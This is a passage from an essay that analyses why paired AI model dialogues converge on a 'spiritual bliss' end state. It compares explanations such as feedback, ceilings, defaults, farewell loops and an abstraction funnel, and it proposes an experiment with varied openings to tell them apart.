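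Other evidence points the opposite way. Bowman and Fish describe Bowman's attempt to recreate the "infinite backrooms", a set of online conversations between Claude instances that tend toward prophecies about the end of the world in the style of a computer terminal. Bowman wrote instructions meant to steer the copies in that direction, but they produced almost nothing like it and kept reaching the bliss state instead. He had imitated the online prompts without copying them exactly, so better prompts might have worked, but his openings were clearly not neutral.

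Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kyle Fish for 80,000 Hours, writes that the bliss state appeared even in interactions that began adversarially. This is consistent with the automated audits, though only 13% of them entered the state within 50 turns. In another test, the MATS researcher put Claude agents into forum threads modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After about turn 20, the agents were calling their own conversation a demonstration of consciousness.

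GPT-4o seems to have at least two end states. Two people gave copies of GPT-4o open invitations, and the copies ended up rewording long bullet-point lists about technology and AI for each other. A third person connected a plain GPT-4o to one with a mystical persona, and the two ended up writing about stillness and sanctuary. A single default that GPT-4o reaches from any opening can't explain both results.

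*Mapping LLM attractor states* tested whether a model's state still reflects the preceding conversation. It fed DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection, then asked the model which part of it felt most alive. The answers fell into five groups. A simple statistical model trained on half the conversations predicted the groups for the other half with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

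The conversation still mattered a good deal at the end. This is less surprising than it would be in self-dialogue, because human messages kept supplying new material. A reader also noted that the emotional wording of the question may have created the groups. Still, a long transcript doesn't by itself make a model return to a single state.

### Why runaway feedback would separate the openings

In the worked example, strong exaggeration (*a* = 1.1) carries dialogues that open on either side of a tipping point to opposite extremes, even if their openings differ only slightly. With the tipping point at −20, a dialogue that opens at −15 reaches pure bliss at turn 34, while one that opens at −25 reaches the bleakest possible state at turn 30.

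The same would apply to subjects. A dialogue about climbing should become more and more focused on climbing, much as the two ChatGPT instances became fervent promoters of meatballs. If feedback were the only cause, we would therefore expect dialogues to end in many different extremes. They would all reach the same one only if their openings were on the same side of the tipping point, which is quite possible when every opening is a friendly invitation to explore.

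One version of feedback would also bring opposite openings together. Assistants usually share joy and respond to gloom with comfort. Suppose each reply multiplies the previous message's score by *a* = 1.1 if it is positive and by 0.9 if it is negative, then adds a tilt of 2. A dialogue that opens at 30 reaches pure bliss at turn 10. One that opens at −60 takes about 14 turns to climb back to neutral, then rises the same way and reaches bliss at turn 32.

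This seems a plausible description of a friendly chatbot. The comfort erases the difference between openings, and the feedback takes over only after that. Bias therefore accumulates, with a restoring pull on one side of the scale.

### A ceiling or a default

Simple accumulation can also produce a shared ending if every dialogue drifts upward until it reaches the top of the scale. With full carry-over and a tilt of 2, a dialogue that opens at 30 reaches the top at turn 35, and one that opens at −60 reaches it at turn 80. They stay 90 points apart until the first one reaches the top. Researchers who stopped after 30 turns, when the second dialogue had only reached neutral, would find that the opening mattered a great deal.

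A ceiling could explain why dialogues end in a similar tone, but not why they end on the same subject, since speakers can be as warm as possible and still discuss climbing. A ceiling also explains little about GPT-5.2, whose dialogues ended in polished slogans and decision rules, unless that model's bias is toward optimization instead of warmth.

If the default account is right, both the mood and the subject of the opening should fade. This fits the results for the openings that were nearly alike, and the way Ko and Geiping's models ended in their own styles across 20 debate topics. It is also consistent with the differences between models and between OLMo checkpoints, since each can have its own default.

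The arithmetic dialogues are evidence against this explanation. In the earlier two-state example, only about 3% of the difference between openings remained after 60 turns. If the opening's influence faded that fast in DeepSeek V4 Flash's dialogues, starting with arithmetic should hardly have mattered by the end. The dialogues might still reach bliss eventually if arithmetic is unusually persistent, like "Papua New Guinea" in the BERT chains that repeated it, but a default that takes hundreds of turns to appear can't explain endings that most models reach within 30.

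### The common route

Bowman described conversations that exhaust their topic, turn to thanks, and end in bliss. This sequence suggests another reason for the shared ending. Every topic runs out, so almost any opening would bring the copies to a point where they say goodbye but can't leave, and from there to the same ending.

In Anthropic's sample dialogue, two copies of Mythos Preview discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine, write a sonnet together, and thank each other. Each then tries to give the other the last word, and they keep exchanging handshake emoji and a turtle. Farewells also took over many of the MATS dialogues. In one group, farewells took up 30 to 50% of the turns, while the messages shrank from paragraphs to single words and then to punctuation.

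This explanation fits the exceptions well, because the dialogues that avoided bliss always had an obvious next step. In arithmetic, anyone who has solved one problem can set another. GPT-5.2 ended many messages by offering another version or asking for more details, so its dialogues rarely reached a natural stopping point. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Grok 4.3's courtroom saga always had another hearing ahead.

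But the last step seems to be separate from the others. Newer Claude models still exchange goodbyes and shorten their messages to single emoji, yet Anthropic no longer finds the bliss ending in them. An endless farewell therefore doesn't explain why Opus 4's thanks turned into talk of cosmic unity, while two copies of Opus 4.6 are more likely to end on a wave or a thumbs-up. Explaining that difference still requires a bias or a default that varies between models.

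Exhausting another topic also can't be the only way dialogues reach the subject of consciousness, because many Opus 4 dialogues were about it almost from the start.

Running out of new material doesn't by itself lead to a spiritual theme either. When Maiti and colleagues connected base models in conversation, the models usually became repetitive too, but one conversation ended in a list of local shops.

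### Many subjects, few abstractions

A fourth explanation is that philosophy may be where any conversation goes when it has nothing specific to focus on. One of Alexander's readers suggested this, comparing the bliss state to a Wikipedia game. Players start at almost any article and click the first link in the text of each page, and they usually end up at "Philosophy".

The game works because articles usually begin with a definition, which places the subject in a broader category. The article on botany describes it as a branch of natural science and biology, so the first link leads to something more general. Thousands of other articles also lead to biology or natural science within a few clicks. Once two paths reach the same article, they stay together, because the rule always picks the same link on a given page. The path can reach philosophy without any single link leaning toward it, as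 long as each link leads to a slightly more general topic than the last.

A dialogue could narrow as its subjects become more general. If each step up in generality leaves a tenth as many subjects, a million subjects shrink to one in six steps. A dialogue about climbing might move to fear, then to the mind, then to what it is like to be an AI. The per-turn bias would be toward abstraction, and different openings would end in the same place because many specific subjects lead to the same few general ones. Loops in which models repeatedly describe and redraw a picture seem to narrow similarly, turning hundreds of different prompts into a dozen motifs.

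The funnel is an attractive explanation for dialogues that start with something concrete. In one pattern in the MATS results, dialogues moved from concrete topics to techno-spiritual improvisation and then to an endless farewell. The funnel also explains why the theme is so abstract, which a ceiling on warmth does not.

But GPT-5.2's dialogues often became more specific. Its copies moved from the meaning of a busy life to the rules for one paragraph, and from climbing in general to the angle of a toe. Conversations therefore don't become abstract unless the model tends to make replies more general, and that tendency seems to vary between models. Opus 4's dialogues also had little left to narrow, since most turned to AI and consciousness right away.

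Even if every opening led to philosophy, that would explain only the subject of the conversations. People can discuss philosophy drily, and Wikipedia's article on it uses neither folded hands nor "Namaste", so the subject alone doesn't explain why they appear.

Conversations may become more alike once models start discussing themselves. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used prompts to make GPT, Claude and Gemini models keep attending to their own processing. Their descriptions of this state were more alike across the three families than their descriptions of any control state. Exposing the models to ideas about consciousness wasn't enough to produce the effects. This suggests that models have a narrower range of things to say about their own experience than about consciousness in general. However, the prompts put every model in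 the same state from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that conversations on different subjects lead to it.

### Testing openings that differ

To separate these explanations, researchers would need openings that vary in mood, subject and abstraction independently. They could combine four moods (hostile, gloomy, neutral and cheerful) with four subjects, such as AI, climbing, tax law and arithmetic. Writing a concrete version (e.g. a failed climb) and a general version (e.g. why people take risks) of each combination would give 32 openings.

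The standing instruction should be plain, perhaps just a request to continue the conversation. It shouldn't promise freedom or mention AI, because it stays in the input for the whole dialogue. People should write the first four or so messages as an exchange between the two speakers. Several messages give the opening a fair chance of affecting the dialogue, since a cheerful assistant can easily dismiss a single gloomy line. After that, nobody should steer the dialogue, and the copies shouldn't have permanent roles as hostile or gloomy characters.

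Twenty dialogues per opening would give 640 per model, or 160 for each mood. If half of them reached bliss, the standard error for each mood would be about 4 percentage points. The models should include at least one that reaches bliss from a greeting, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and one that doesn't, such as GPT-4.1 nano. Sixty turns may be too few, since simple accumulation could take 80 to bring a gloomy dialogue to the top. Running some dialogues for 200 turns would help distinguish those that are slowly approaching the same end state from those that are heading for a different one.

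A judge that doesn't know the opening should score mood, subject and abstraction separately at every turn. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Gloomy or hostile openings | Concrete subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway feedback | Become gloomier or more hostile | Become an obsession |
| Ceiling | Warm up at the same rate as the others and arrive later | Can stay the same throughout |
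| Default | Lose their mood, quickly at first and then more slowly | Fade, whatever the subject |
| Common route | Change little until the topic runs out | Disappear after the thanks, and last if the topic never runs out |
| Funnel | Can keep their mood while the subject broadens | Become general before they become spiritual |

Testing arithmetic requires an extra comparison, starting some dialogues with a single problem that has a definite answer and others with a drill in which each speaker sets the next problem. If only the drill keeps the copies out of bliss, that supports the common route. If both do, the subject itself probably matters.

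Researchers could also give a program the last ten messages of each dialogue and have it guess the opening. With 32 openings, it would be right about 3% of the time by chance. If it does no better than that after 200 turns, the messages contain no trace of the opening that the program can detect. If it can still identify the opening's subject but not its mood, the dialogues have converged in manner but not in subject, as GPT-5.2's did when they stayed on climbing.
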